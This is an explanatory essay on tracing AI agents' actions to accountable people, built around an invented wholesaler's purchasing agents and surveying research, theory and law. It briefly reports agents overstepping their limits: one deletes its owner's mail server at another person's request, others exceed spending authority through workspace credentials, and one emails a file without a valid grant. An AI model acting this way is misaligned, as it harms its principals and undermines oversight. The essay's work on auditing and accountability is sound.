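# Accountability Chains for AI Agents: Tracing Roles, Workflows and Workspaces to the People Who Answer for Them

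## What an accountability chain connects

An accountability chain for AI agents is the set of recorded links between an agent's action and the person or organisation that must answer for it. An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model repeatedly plans a step towards a goal, acts through tools such as an email account or an ordering system, and observes the result. Companies use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers. Because the model plans the steps, an agent can commit money or delete a file without anyone choosing that particular act. Someone will later want to know who allowed it and who has to explain it.

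Companies have long had to settle the same questions about employees. Much of what they use, such as spending limits, signatures and audit trails, carries over to agents, but some of it does not. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., August 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, points out that a firm can start many copies of an agent from one specification, that those copies have transient identities, and that dismissal and liability do not deter software. It concludes that each agent needs an identifiable party who answers for its actions, for the business process it carries out and for the guardrails around it.

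### The parts and the parties

Harbour Foods Ltd, an invented wholesaler, has handed part of its purchasing to AI agents in three roles. The buyer places orders with suppliers, up to €5,000 each. The payment checker compares invoices with orders before any money leaves the account, and the supplier correspondent reads and writes the emails. The buyer and the correspondent run in a purchasing workspace, and the payment checker runs in a finance workspace. Ana, the operations manager, owns all three roles at first. At Harbour Foods, this means she sets their limits and has to explain what they do. Ben heads finance.

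A role is a named set of duties and permissions. An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, and it takes on a role. Suppose three instances of the same product, with the same settings, fill the buyer role at once, and one of them orders the same oil twice. A record that names only the buyer role doesn't show which instance did it. Reid and colleagues count each instance as a distinct agent because each works from its own context. Microsoft makes a similar distinction in Entra Agent ID, its system for giving agents identities, where individual agent identities come from a parent definition called a "blueprint".

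A workflow is a linked series of steps towards one result, and it often crosses roles. Restocking at Harbour Foods begins with a request from the warehouse, goes through a quote, an order and an invoice check, and ends in a payment. A workspace is the bounded environment an agent runs in, including its files, memory, tools, accounts and credentials. A firm that confuses role with workspace can badly misjudge its exposure, because the role sets only what the buyer is allowed to do, and what it is able to do depends largely on the workspace. If the purchasing workspace holds the login to a bank account with no limit, the buyer can exceed its €5,000 ceiling, which is only an instruction.

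Where an agent runs also affects whether anyone can identify it. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the common practice of running an agent on an employee's machine under the employee's account. This is impersonation, because the agent acts with the employee's credentials and others cannot tell the two apart. Under delegation, the agent receives limited authority of its own, and the record distinguishes the agent from whoever granted that authority.

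The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. For all three roles, the principal is Harbour Foods, acting through Ana. The accountable party is the identifiable person or organisation that must explain the agent's conduct and bear the consequences. The two are often the same, but they can differ even in ordinary office work. Suppose a warehouse clerk types that olive oil is running low, and the buyer orders €4,000 worth. There are then three correct answers to who is "behind" the agent: the clerk gave the instruction, Ana owns the role and has to explain the order inside the company, and Harbour Foods owes the supplier the money.

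The answers matter more when nobody should have followed the instruction. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request and without the owner's knowledge. The paper names four candidates for responsibility without choosing between them: the person who asked, the agent, the owner who had not configured access controls, and the developers who had given the agent unrestricted power to run commands. The definitions above rule out the agent, since it is neither a person nor an organisation, but the other three remain candidates.

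In technical papers, a "principal" can be software as well as a human, so a trace that ends at a principal may not have reached a person. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026), the "principal" is a supervising agent that hands subtasks to other agents. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the "originating principal" may be a human user, a service or an upstream agent.

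Papers define "owner" differently. *Owner-Harm* (2026) defines the owner as the party that deploys the agent, grants it access to resources and is accountable for what it does. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) separates these roles. There, the owner keeps the agent running and can stop it, while the authority to act for a principal is called the mandate. Different parties can hold the two, as when a vendor operates an agent whose mandate a customer holds. Revoking the mandate ends the agent's authority but doesn't shut it down. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) instead distinguishes ownership, which ties an agent to a responsible human, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act.

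Microsoft divides the job among three roles in Entra Agent ID. An owner is a technical administrator and is optional. A sponsor answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it, and every new agent identity must have at least one sponsor. A manager is the person the agent reports to in the organisation's hierarchy. Ana would be a sponsor under this scheme, and somebody in IT might be the owner. The all-in-one definition probably works for a hobbyist with a single agent, but it stops working when a vendor, an IT department and a business manager each have some of the responsibility.

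### One order, traced back

On a Tuesday in March the buyer places the €4,000 order for olive oil. If Harbour Foods has kept its records properly, the chain looks like this:

| Link | Entry for this order |
|---|---|
| Action | Order 1182, olive oil, €4,000, sent to the supplier at 10:14 |
| Agent instance | Buyer instance 7 |
| Workspace | Purchasing |
| Workflow | Restocking, which the warehouse clerk's request opened at 9:50 |
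| Role | Buyer, with authority to place orders up to €5,000 |
| Delegation | From Ana to the buyer role, valid 1 March to 31 May |
| Accountable party | Ana, operations manager |
| Principal | Harbour Foods Ltd |

Ana never saw order 1182, and the chain does not imply that she did. She answers for it because she granted an authority that covers it. If the order had been for €6,000, the same links would still lead to her and the company, but no delegation would cover the amount. Investigators would then ask how the buyer was able to place the order.

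The dates on a delegation matter because they can change who needs to be questioned, and about what. Reid and colleagues give the example of a procurement agent with authority to spend $20,000. Partway through several days of negotiation, its principal notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent, which checked its authority only once, at the start, closes the deal above the new limit. If the record held only the current limit, the agent would appear to have exceeded its authority. A record that included the history would show that the correction never reached the agent.

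The table also shows that Ana owns both the role that spends and the role that checks the spending. A careful auditor would dislike this because it fits poorly with separation of duties, the rule that one party may not both perform and approve a sensitive action.

### Which agent did it, and on whose authority

Reid and colleagues separate two questions an investigator has to answer: which agent and which step produced an outcome (causal attribution), and on whose authority that agent acted (principal attribution). An investigator can answer either question without being able to answer the other.

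Causal attribution comes first. Harbour Foods receives forty cases of oil when it wanted forty bottles. The correspondent had summarised the supplier's email, the buyer had taken the quantity from the summary, and the payment checker had found that the invoice matched the order. The information about what happened is spread across three agents' contexts. Reid and colleagues list three ways attribution can fail. The record may be incomplete or fragmented. It may be complete, but the decisive step may still be hard to identify. Here, it could be the loose summary or the buyer's failure to question an unusual quantity. Or there may be no decisive step because the harm resulted from many individually reasonable actions, in which case it can be attributed only to the whole set of agents.

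They think better record-keeping would fix the first two failures. That seems right for the fragmented record but optimistic for the complete one, where the investigator already has every entry and lacks a way to decide between them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across them.

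Principal attribution starts where the causal search ends. The investigator has found the agent at fault and now needs a person or an organisation. Reid and colleagues describe three ways in which this fails:

- **Shared credentials.** The agent acts through an account that several principals share, or that belongs to none. If the buyer, the payment checker and two of Ben's staff all log in to the accounting system as "ops-automation", the entry for a payment fits any of them.
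- **Several users, no record per task.** One agent serves many people and the log does not show for whom it did each task. The correspondent writes to suppliers for Ana, for Ben and for the warehouse. An email promising early payment carries the correspondent's identifier and no trace of who wanted it sent.
- **Identities that lead nowhere.** Each agent has its own identifier, but the company's identity system does not properly link it to an accountable principal. The investigator learns that it was buyer instance 7 and can get no further.

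Reid and colleagues judge all three to be gaps in a company's controls that can be closed with technology already in mature standards. They recommend giving each agent instance a persistent identifier tied to a named owner, who oversees its configuration and behaviour. The agent should not use shared logins or its principal's own. NIST similarly advises that agents have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them. But it also reports that people now commonly hand agents their personal and work credentials, so companies are not necessarily using the available fix. Reid and colleagues' judgement also applies only to agents under a single organisation. When Harbour Foods' buyer deals with a supplier's selling agent, each company holds half of the record, and nobody can join the halves without shared identity and audit arrangements.

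Entering a name in the sponsor field is also not enough to establish who will answer for an agent. Microsoft's system lets a company enter certain kinds of group as the sponsor, and every member then has a sponsor's rights. In a group of forty, there may be no one who expects to have to explain order 1182.

Principal attribution can still be possible when the search for a cause fails. Reid and colleagues suggest that a company assign operational accountability in advance to roles, system owners or approvers. Ana can then answer for the forty cases of oil even if nobody finds out which agent went wrong.

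### Why a complete log is not enough

Companies that describe their agents as "fully logged" tend to blur authentication, authorisation, logging and accountability. Authentication verifies an agent's identity, authorisation settles whether it may place an order, and logging records that it did. Accountability means that somebody has to explain the order and bear the consequences. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry separate questions about authentication, authorisation and auditing. One of the auditing questions was how to bind an agent's actions back to a human authorisation, which even a long log may not do.

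Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, work through a teaching case with invented records. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For any email with an attachment, its policy requires a signed-in person to first approve a grant, a formal permission naming the recipient and the file, on a separate authorisation server. Clicking to confirm is not enough. One day in March the agent emails a document to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation under an employee's account, and the mail gateway's log confirms delivery, but the authorisation server holds no grant that covers the email. If the server's log is complete, the firm's claim is false for that month. For another email, the server's log has been lost and the agent's entry names no grant, so an auditor cannot tell whether a grant covered it.

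Zhao and colleagues also distinguish a log's integrity from its completeness. Signatures and hash chains make later changes to existing entries detectable, but they cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. To find missing events, an auditor needs a second record that the agent does not write, such as the gateway's.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove a general result behind such cases. Checking whether an agent kept a rule requires certain fields. For example, the rule "an order above €3,000 needs prior approval" requires an amount and an approval. If a required field is missing from every entry that could have supplied it, no one can decide from the log whether the agent kept the rule, however many other events the log contains. The proof is short, and they call the finding "not a deep result". Their notion of accountability is narrower than the one above.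 It requires an auditor to determine compliance and assign responsibility, but responsibility may fall on a component of the system. A finding that a faulty plug-in caused a leak would therefore count, even if it left open who answers for the plug-in.

Even a recorded approval is weaker evidence than it appears. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) read 121 documents covering four AI coding tools, the platform controls on their output and the terms of seven providers. For each step of the work, they asked who had authority, who executed, who had to verify, who bore the consequence and what record remained. The terms make users responsible for checking the agent's code, but they found no record described in the documentation that would show a user had done so. GitHub's audit log, for example, records that someone submitted a review but not whether the review approved the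 change. The study covers what vendors publish, not what programmers do, so it cannot show how often users skip the check, but it does show that a later investigator would struggle to find out.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) reaches a similar point from the legal side. A log that records only what happened, when, and whether the system permitted it cannot show whether a human could have intervened, because that depends on whether someone had the authority and enough time to act. For order 1182, the log would also need to record that Ana had the authority to cancel the order and how many minutes she had to do it. According to Zhao and colleagues, even complete records cannot establish what the approver understood or who bears legal responsibility.

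Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the chain. Theory can give reasons why someone should answer for an agent, and legal sources can establish what the law requires, but neither shows what companies do. Formal models can test whether one principal can hold many roles without contradiction, and technical designs can show whether software can implement the links. Experiments can show whether agents stay within their authority, while studies of people can show whether being named as responsible changes how someone like Ana behaves. Measurements and surveys can show how often anyone can trace a deployed agent. Case reports can show where a particular chain held or broke, but not how typical it was.

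## Theory: why someone must answer for an agent, and whether someone always can

The case for tracing every agent to a person or an organisation starts from the definition of accountability in Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but the definition works just as well in a company. When Ana explains order 1182 to the board of Harbour Foods, she is the actor and the board is the forum.

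Bovens includes the possibility of consequences in his definition of accountability. Without it, the actor is only supplying information. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. Openness alone isn't enough, because no particular forum has to examine what the actor discloses.

### From delegation back to a person

An AI agent can do part of what this definition requires of an actor. The buyer can explain an order and answer follow-up questions, although its explanation may not match what led to the order. Consequences are difficult to impose because dismissal and liability do not deter software, and the buyer owns nothing it could use to compensate a supplier.

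Developers penalise models during training, which changes how the models behave. This looks more like what Bovens calls control than accountability, because it doesn't require anyone to explain and justify what they did. Control is a wider category that also includes orders and financial incentives. A legislature could perhaps give agents something to lose, for example by requiring an insured fund for each one, but somebody would have to pay into the fund, and that would again be a person or a company.

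Strøm's *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (2000) analyses parliamentary government as a series of delegations. It uses agency theory, which studies how one party gets another to act on its behalf. Voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants. As Bovens puts it, accountability runs in the opposite direction. A minister is therefore both the forum to which civil servants answer and an actor who answers to parliament.

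Harbour Foods delegates purchasing to Ana, and she delegates ordering to the buyer role. A minister can discipline a civil servant, but Ana can't make the buyer face consequences, so she or the company still has to answer to the board or a supplier for what the buyer does. If the buyer hands part of the job to a second agent, the second can report to the first, but neither can face consequences, so the chain has to continue upwards until it reaches a party that can.

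The forum can be someone outside that chain. A supplier with an unpaid invoice never delegated anything to Ana, but it can take Harbour Foods to court. The board may ask whether Ana set sensible limits, while the court asks whether the company owes the money. Bovens uses the term "the problem of many eyes" for cases where several forums judge the same conduct by different standards. This problem is one reason a chain should record both an accountable party and a principal.

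All this shows where a chain must lead if somebody is to answer for an agent's action, but not that somebody should always answer for it, or that the party at the end of the chain deserves blame.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, identified the problem of many hands: when many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. The forty cases of oil present the same problem. The clerk typed a vague request, Ana approved the role's limits, somebody in IT connected the mailbox, and a vendor updated the model, so each can blame the others. Software also creates new excuses. Programmers can call bugs inevitable, staff can blame the computer, and vendors can disclaim liability in the licence.

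Bovens lists four ways for a forum to respond. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, go to the person at the top, pick any member to answer for everyone, or judge each person by their own contribution. He thinks the last is the most morally adequate, but it requires the forum to find out who did what, which is the original problem.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, thinks forums give up too early on holding individuals responsible. For example, he rejects the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it clears one person it clears everyone. But he concedes that even after a forum has assigned all the blame it fairly can, the total may fall short of the harm. His examples are oil spills, financial crises and terrorist attacks, so the shortfall can occur without AI.

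The responsibility gap is a more basic objection, because it would remain even if only one person were involved. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

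A machine that learns while it operates doesn't fit this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable financial cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters since installation. The error wasn't a defect in the usual sense either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be justly responsible for what it does. He also considers giving up these machines unrealistic.

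The argument requires only that an agent be unpredictable, so it can apply even to the many current agents that do not retrain their models on the job. A supplier's email or an old note in the agent's memory can make its behavior hard to predict. Closer supervision doesn't easily solve the problem. Matthias observes that a human can't supervise a machine that is too fast or has better information, and that a machine would have little point if an expert had to check every result. If Ana checked every order line by line, she would regain control but lose most of the benefit of having a buyer.

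In *Four responsibility gaps with artificial intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Matthias's argument seems strongest for culpability. Ana may not deserve blame for an order she could not have foreseen, but she can still explain how the buyer got the authority to place it.

### Assigning responsibility in advance

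One reply to both objections is to assign accountability in advance, as Reid and colleagues suggest for agents. Thompson proposes a version for organisations in general, in which an organisation that has had a failure names specific people to monitor its structure and to change it, or recommend changes, where they find flaws. If they neglect that duty, it will be clear whom to blame for the next failure, however many people contributed to it. He wants new posts for this work because he thinks adding a duty to existing job descriptions is not enough. Entering Ana's name in a sponsor field comes close to just adding a duty to her existing job.

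His overseers must be independent and know the organisation well. He admits that these requirements conflict, because much of the necessary knowledge comes from colleagues inside the organisation. For agents, the obvious overseer is someone like Ana, who understands purchasing but also benefits when the buyer works quickly.

The proposal weakens Matthias's objection by changing what a person has to foresee. Thompson argues that an executive need not have foreseen a subordinate's particular act, as long as the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Ana could have predicted that an agent reading suppliers' emails would sometimes get a quantity wrong, even if she could not have predicted that forty bottles would become forty cases on a given day. She could have required approval for unusual quantities. Matthias allows in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer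 might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. People do control the decision to put an unpredictable machine to work. A handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, goes further and argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem.

But suppose Ana set sensible limits, reviewed them regularly, and the harm happened anyway. She neglected no duty, so Thompson's scheme gives no reason to blame her. The company can pay the supplier and Ana can explain what happened, but that only decides who bears the cost. In Matthias's example, a technician steering a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm loses it in a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society absorbs the loss without singling anyone out. Advance assignment therefore seems to meet Bovens's definition without showing that anyone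 is culpable. It also works badly if the named person has no power to change the system and serves only as a scapegoat.

### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue mathematically that assigning responsibility to individuals must sometimes fail. They model a group of people and AI agents who influence one another's actions. For each type of outcome, an accountability framework divides responsibility into shares among the members. A legitimate framework has to satisfy four axioms:

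- Attributability: a member can have a share only if its action had a causal effect on the outcome.
- Foreseeability bound: a member's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given what that member did and knew at the time.
- Non-vacuity: at least one member's share must reach a fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to exactly 1.

The theorem uses two of the four dimensions on which each agent's autonomy is scored. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent takes an action its human supervisor would not approve. Epistemic autonomy is the fraction of the information in the agent's beliefs that the supervisor's beliefs do not share. The agent's compound autonomy is the product of the two, so an agent that scores 0.8 and 0.9 has a compound autonomy of 0.72.

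The theorem also requires a feedback loop that joins humans and agents. Suppose the correspondent reports suppliers' offers to Ana, Ana adjusts the buyer's instructions, and the buyer's orders produce new emails for the correspondent to handle. That is a loop of three. C_min is the smallest such mixed loop in the group, and |C_min| is the number of members in it, counting people and agents alike. Let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy among the agents that take part in mixed loops. Tibebu and Shemtaga's result is that no framework can satisfy all four axioms if

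Λ > 1 − 1/|C_min|

They call the right-hand side the Accountability Horizon. If the smallest loop has three members, the horizon is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, and if it has ten, the horizon is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. If people review the agents' output and the agents do not adapt to the reviewers within the same round of decisions, there is no loop, so the theorem doesn't apply, however autonomous the agents are.

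The proof has three steps:

1. Choose an outcome that only members of the smallest loop can affect. By attributability, everyone outside the loop has a share of zero.
2. A lemma puts every loop member's foresight of that outcome at 1 − Λ or less, on the ground that each member's prediction depends on an agent whose reasoning is partly hidden from it. By the foreseeability bound, no share can exceed 1 − Λ, so the shares together cannot exceed |C_min| × (1 − Λ).
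3. Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1. They can do so only if |C_min| × (1 − Λ) is at least 1, which means that Λ is no higher than 1 − 1/|C_min|.

If Λ is 0.7 in the Harbour Foods loop, each of the three members can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility. Together they can bear 0.9, so a tenth belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga get the same shortfall from an invented trading desk when they raise Λ to 0.7. At the desk's starting Λ of 0.621, the shares could total 1.137, narrowly above the 1 needed to cover all the responsibility.

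The contradiction does not depend on the non-vacuity axiom, but the axiom matters for larger loops. Ten members with Λ at 0.9 can satisfy the other three axioms if each takes a tenth of the responsibility. To anyone worried about the problem of many hands, this split looks like an example of the problem. A minimum share of 0.2 would rule out this split and lower the threshold for a loop of ten from 0.9 to 0.8.

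If the theorem holds, better records cannot remove the shortfall. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that audit trails and oversight boards affect how a framework divides responsibility, but the limit depends on what the members could foresee. Transparency helps only by making an agent's beliefs less independent, which counts as reducing its autonomy. The chain for order 1182 would still lead to Ana, but assigning her more than 0.3 of the responsibility for an outcome of this kind would violate an axiom.

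The model also allows AI agents to hold shares, which conflicts with the argument that they cannot face consequences. If only people could hold shares, completeness would require Ana, the only person in her loop, to have a share of 1, but the lemma limits her share to 1 − Λ. Any autonomy above zero would then make a legitimate framework impossible. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's hospital example, a physician and two agents form a loop with Λ at 0.175, well below the threshold. Even there, at least 17.5% of the responsibility has to fall on software.

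### What liability rules give up

Legal systems already assign responsibility in ways that these axioms forbid. Three familiar rules do so differently:

| Rule | Who answers | Axiom it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | An employer, for wrongs that employees commit in their work | The foreseeability bound, and attributability if the employer had no causal effect |
| Strict liability | A party that caused the harm, even without fault | The foreseeability bound |
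| Joint and several liability | Any one of several defendants, for the whole loss | Completeness, if a share means what the claimant can demand from each |

Joint liability is a difficult case because if three defendants are each liable for the whole loss, their shares add up to 3. But the claimant can recover the loss only once, and the defendants may then divide the payment among themselves. If a share means what each defendant finally pays, the total is 1 again, and the foreseeability bound is broken whenever someone pays for more than they foresaw. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite the doctrine in support of completeness, since it leaves no part of an indivisible harm unassigned, and as a precedent for the shared accountability they think necessary above the threshold.

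They recognise this way out in general terms. A firm can keep highly autonomous agents and still assign all the responsibility if it drops the requirements of causation and foresight, for example by designating one human overseer. They also accept that the impossibility disappears if attributability requires only that the group as a whole contributed to the outcome, which is close to Bovens's first strategy of holding the organisation to account as a single actor. Giving up the foreseeability bound does no harm to a supplier who wants payment, but it could do Ana considerable harm if the consequence is her dismissal.

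The bound is also much stricter than ordinary judgements of responsibility. If a driver runs a red light with a one-in-fifty chance of hitting someone, and does hit someone, hardly anyone would say that the driver answers for only 2% of the collision. Tibebu and Shemtaga draw the axiom partly from the idea that liability should scale with the probability that the defendant's act caused the harm. That is a different probability, which may be close to 1 once the collision has happened, even though the collision was unlikely beforehand.

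This example also undermines their claim that a legitimate framework always exists below the threshold. If the driver is the only contributor, the axioms leave 98% of the responsibility unassigned, even though there is no AI agent or loop. Their proof assumes that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1. They take this assumption from a principle about legal causation, but it doesn't follow from the model.

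### Problems with the proof and the model

The lemma about foresight fails in a simple case. Suppose the model has only two types of outcome, a payment clearing or failing to clear. If only loop members can affect whether it clears, only they can affect whether it fails to clear, so the lemma applies to both. With Λ at 0.7, the lemma limits each member's probability for either outcome to 0.3. The two probabilities would then add up to at most 0.6, but they must add up to 1.

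The mistake is to infer that an outcome is improbable from a lack of information about the agent. Someone who knows nothing about the buyer's reasoning can still be confident that a routine payment will clear. The lemma may hold for outcomes that were already improbable, but then much of the shortfall would come from their rarity and not from the agents' autonomy. It remains true that if nobody may answer for more than they could foresee, some harm will sometimes go unassigned, but this is a weaker point, and Thompson had already reached it without the mathematics.

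The first step of the proof has a second problem. The step needs an outcome that nobody outside the loop can affect, and Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that one always exists because an outsider's action leaves the loop members' decision rules unchanged. But the action can still change the inputs to those rules. If the board of Harbour Foods halves the purchasing budget, the buyer places different orders even though the board takes no part in the loop. Attributability would then allow the board a share. In a real firm, the people who set budgets, choose vendors and grant access are often outside the daily loop, and an accountability chain is likely to reach them.

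The model's other assumptions are more ordinary restrictions. It holds the pattern of influence fixed during the analysis, but companies add and remove agents, and some agents start others mid-task. It also requires feedback to die down until the loop settles into a single equilibrium. This excludes runaway exchanges between agents, where it could matter most who answers. Finally, the model assumes that an agent's behaviour is a mixture of what its supervisor would have done and something of its own. Tibebu and Shemtaga offer a version without this last assumption, but it relies on the same step from missing information to low probability. They have not estimated Λ for any deployed system.

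The simulations covered 3,000 synthetic groups, each with five people and five agents, random autonomy scores and random links. Groups below the threshold never had unassigned responsibility, and groups with a mixed loop above it always did. This result was guaranteed because the program calculated the unassigned fraction as 1 − |C_min| × (1 − Λ), which is positive exactly when Λ exceeds the threshold, 1 − 1/|C_min|.

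Such a simulation can catch a programming error and show how often random groups cross the line. In another run, on smaller groups with highly autonomous agents, 6.9% crossed it when the minimum share was 0.01 and 27.2% when it was 0.5. Those percentages depend on how the researchers drew the scores, and Tibebu and Shemtaga say that the experiments check the model's internal consistency, not its fit with real systems. A more useful simulation would have let the members act, calculated the probability of each outcome from each member's position, and compared the results with the lemma's limit. With two possible outcomes and Λ at 0.7, the first run would have broken that limit.

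## Legal sources: what laws and official frameworks require of the chain

If the olive oil supplier sues over order 1182, it has to show that the order came from Harbour Foods. It doesn't have to know about Ana, the buyer role or instance 7. Most general law on automated conduct similarly ends the chain at a company and leaves the company to work out the links inside it. Rules that call for a named person or a recorded delegation exist mainly in regulated industries and voluntary guidance.

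### Contracts that software makes

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which almost every US state has enacted, lets the "electronic agents" of two parties form a contract even if no individual reviewed what the software did. Under that rule, Harbour Foods could not reject order 1182 on the grounds that Ana never saw it.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed attribution more directly in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing automated actions. Without such an agreement, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it. For order 1182 that is Harbour Foods, even if a vendor hosts the buyer and wrote all its software. A model law is a template for national legislatures, so Article 7 binds nobody until a country enacts it.

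The user is not always this easy to identify. Suppose an online marketplace runs one purchasing agent for a dozen wholesalers. The marketplace and Harbour Foods could each claim that the other was using the agent to buy the oil. A record of the delegation would probably be the best evidence, although Article 7 doesn't require anyone to keep one.

Article 8 of the model law prevents the other party to a contract from relying on an automated action only if the company could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, this. A supplier that has sold Harbour Foods forty bottles a month for years might have to take back the forty cases, but a supplier that had never dealt with the company probably would not.

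### How tribunals have attributed automated conduct

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares and read in its reply that he could claim the discount after travelling, which was wrong. The airline refused the refund and argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal read this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

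The tribunal asked only whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Moffatt did not have to show which part of the system had failed or who at the airline was in charge of it. The case is weak authority for an agent that spends money, because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts and the chatbot only gave information.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result in a case that became public in January 2026. A chatbot had given a user false information about a university and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The court held that the chatbot was not a legal subject and could not make a promise of its own, and that its words did not express the developer's intention. It then found that the developer was not at fault because it had taken reasonable precautions, and dismissed the claim.

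The two rulings can be reconciled by looking at what each chatbot was set up to do. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its own site to tell customers about its fares, while the Chinese developer offered a general assistant that nobody had set up to negotiate compensation. UNCITRAL's phrase "for that purpose" would distinguish the cases in roughly the same way. The buyer at Harbour Foods is like Air Canada's chatbot in this respect, since its job is to place orders.

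Some disputes depend on what a company knew, which is harder to establish when software acted. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led B2C2's trading program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that they were based on a mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal examined what the programmer knew, because the program was deterministic and could only do what he had set it to do. It found that he had not set out to exploit such a mistake, and B2C2 won.

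That reasoning is hard to apply to the buyer. If a supplier's system offers a drum of oil for €4 and the buyer accepts, no programmer chose the price or a rule that produced it. A court could instead consider what Ana knew when she set the role's limits, but she may never have thought about absurdly low prices.

Responsibility can also extend to the vendor. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company whose software screens job applicants for employers, alleging that it discriminated against him by race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had delegated the rejection of candidates to it. In 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants. Neither ruling found that Workday discriminated. But if the theory holds, the accountability chain needs to include the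 vendor as well as the company that deploys its software.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns whose permission an agent needs. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a user's Amazon account. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction because Amazon was likely to show that the agent had the users' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court soon paused the order. If the judge's view prevails, a perfect record of the user's delegation will not be enough when the agent works in an environment that someone else owns.

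### Autonomy as a defence

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That defence is the one closest to Matthias's responsibility gap.

AB 316 is binding, but defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can still argue that others were at fault. Harbour Foods could not argue that the buyer acted by itself, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the order or that the vendor's update was at fault. Matthias's objection therefore still applies in part, as an argument about foreseeability. The statute also does not require anyone to keep records, although the parties will need them if a vendor and its customer blame each other.

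The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, focuses on the manufacturer. It treats software as a product and imposes liability for defects without requiring the victim to prove fault. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale, which answers the defence that Matthias imagined for the maker of the lift. The executive stuck on the 34th floor still could not claim, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss. Harbour Foods could not claim either, because only natural persons can. The directive gives manufacturers a reason to keep records, because a court presumes that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence the court ordered it to produce.

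### A competent person inside the company

Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign individual people to oversee them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Those people must be competent and trained, and have the authority and support they need. VDE, a German technology association, quotes the Act's definition of a deployer, which broadly covers any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

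The duty covers only high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Harbour Foods' purchasing agents almost certainly fall outside it. If the company also had an agent rank applicants for warehouse jobs, it would need a competent overseer for that agent.

It would not need one yet, however, because Article 26 is already law but does not yet apply to deployers. Lawmakers had set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, then postponed it through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI embedded in products.

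Article 26 leaves the legal duty with the deployer and does not make the overseer bear the consequences of what the system does, so the overseer is not necessarily the accountable party. A company could comply by appointing a well-trained junior employee with the power to stop the agent, while the manager who decided to use it appears nowhere in the oversight record.

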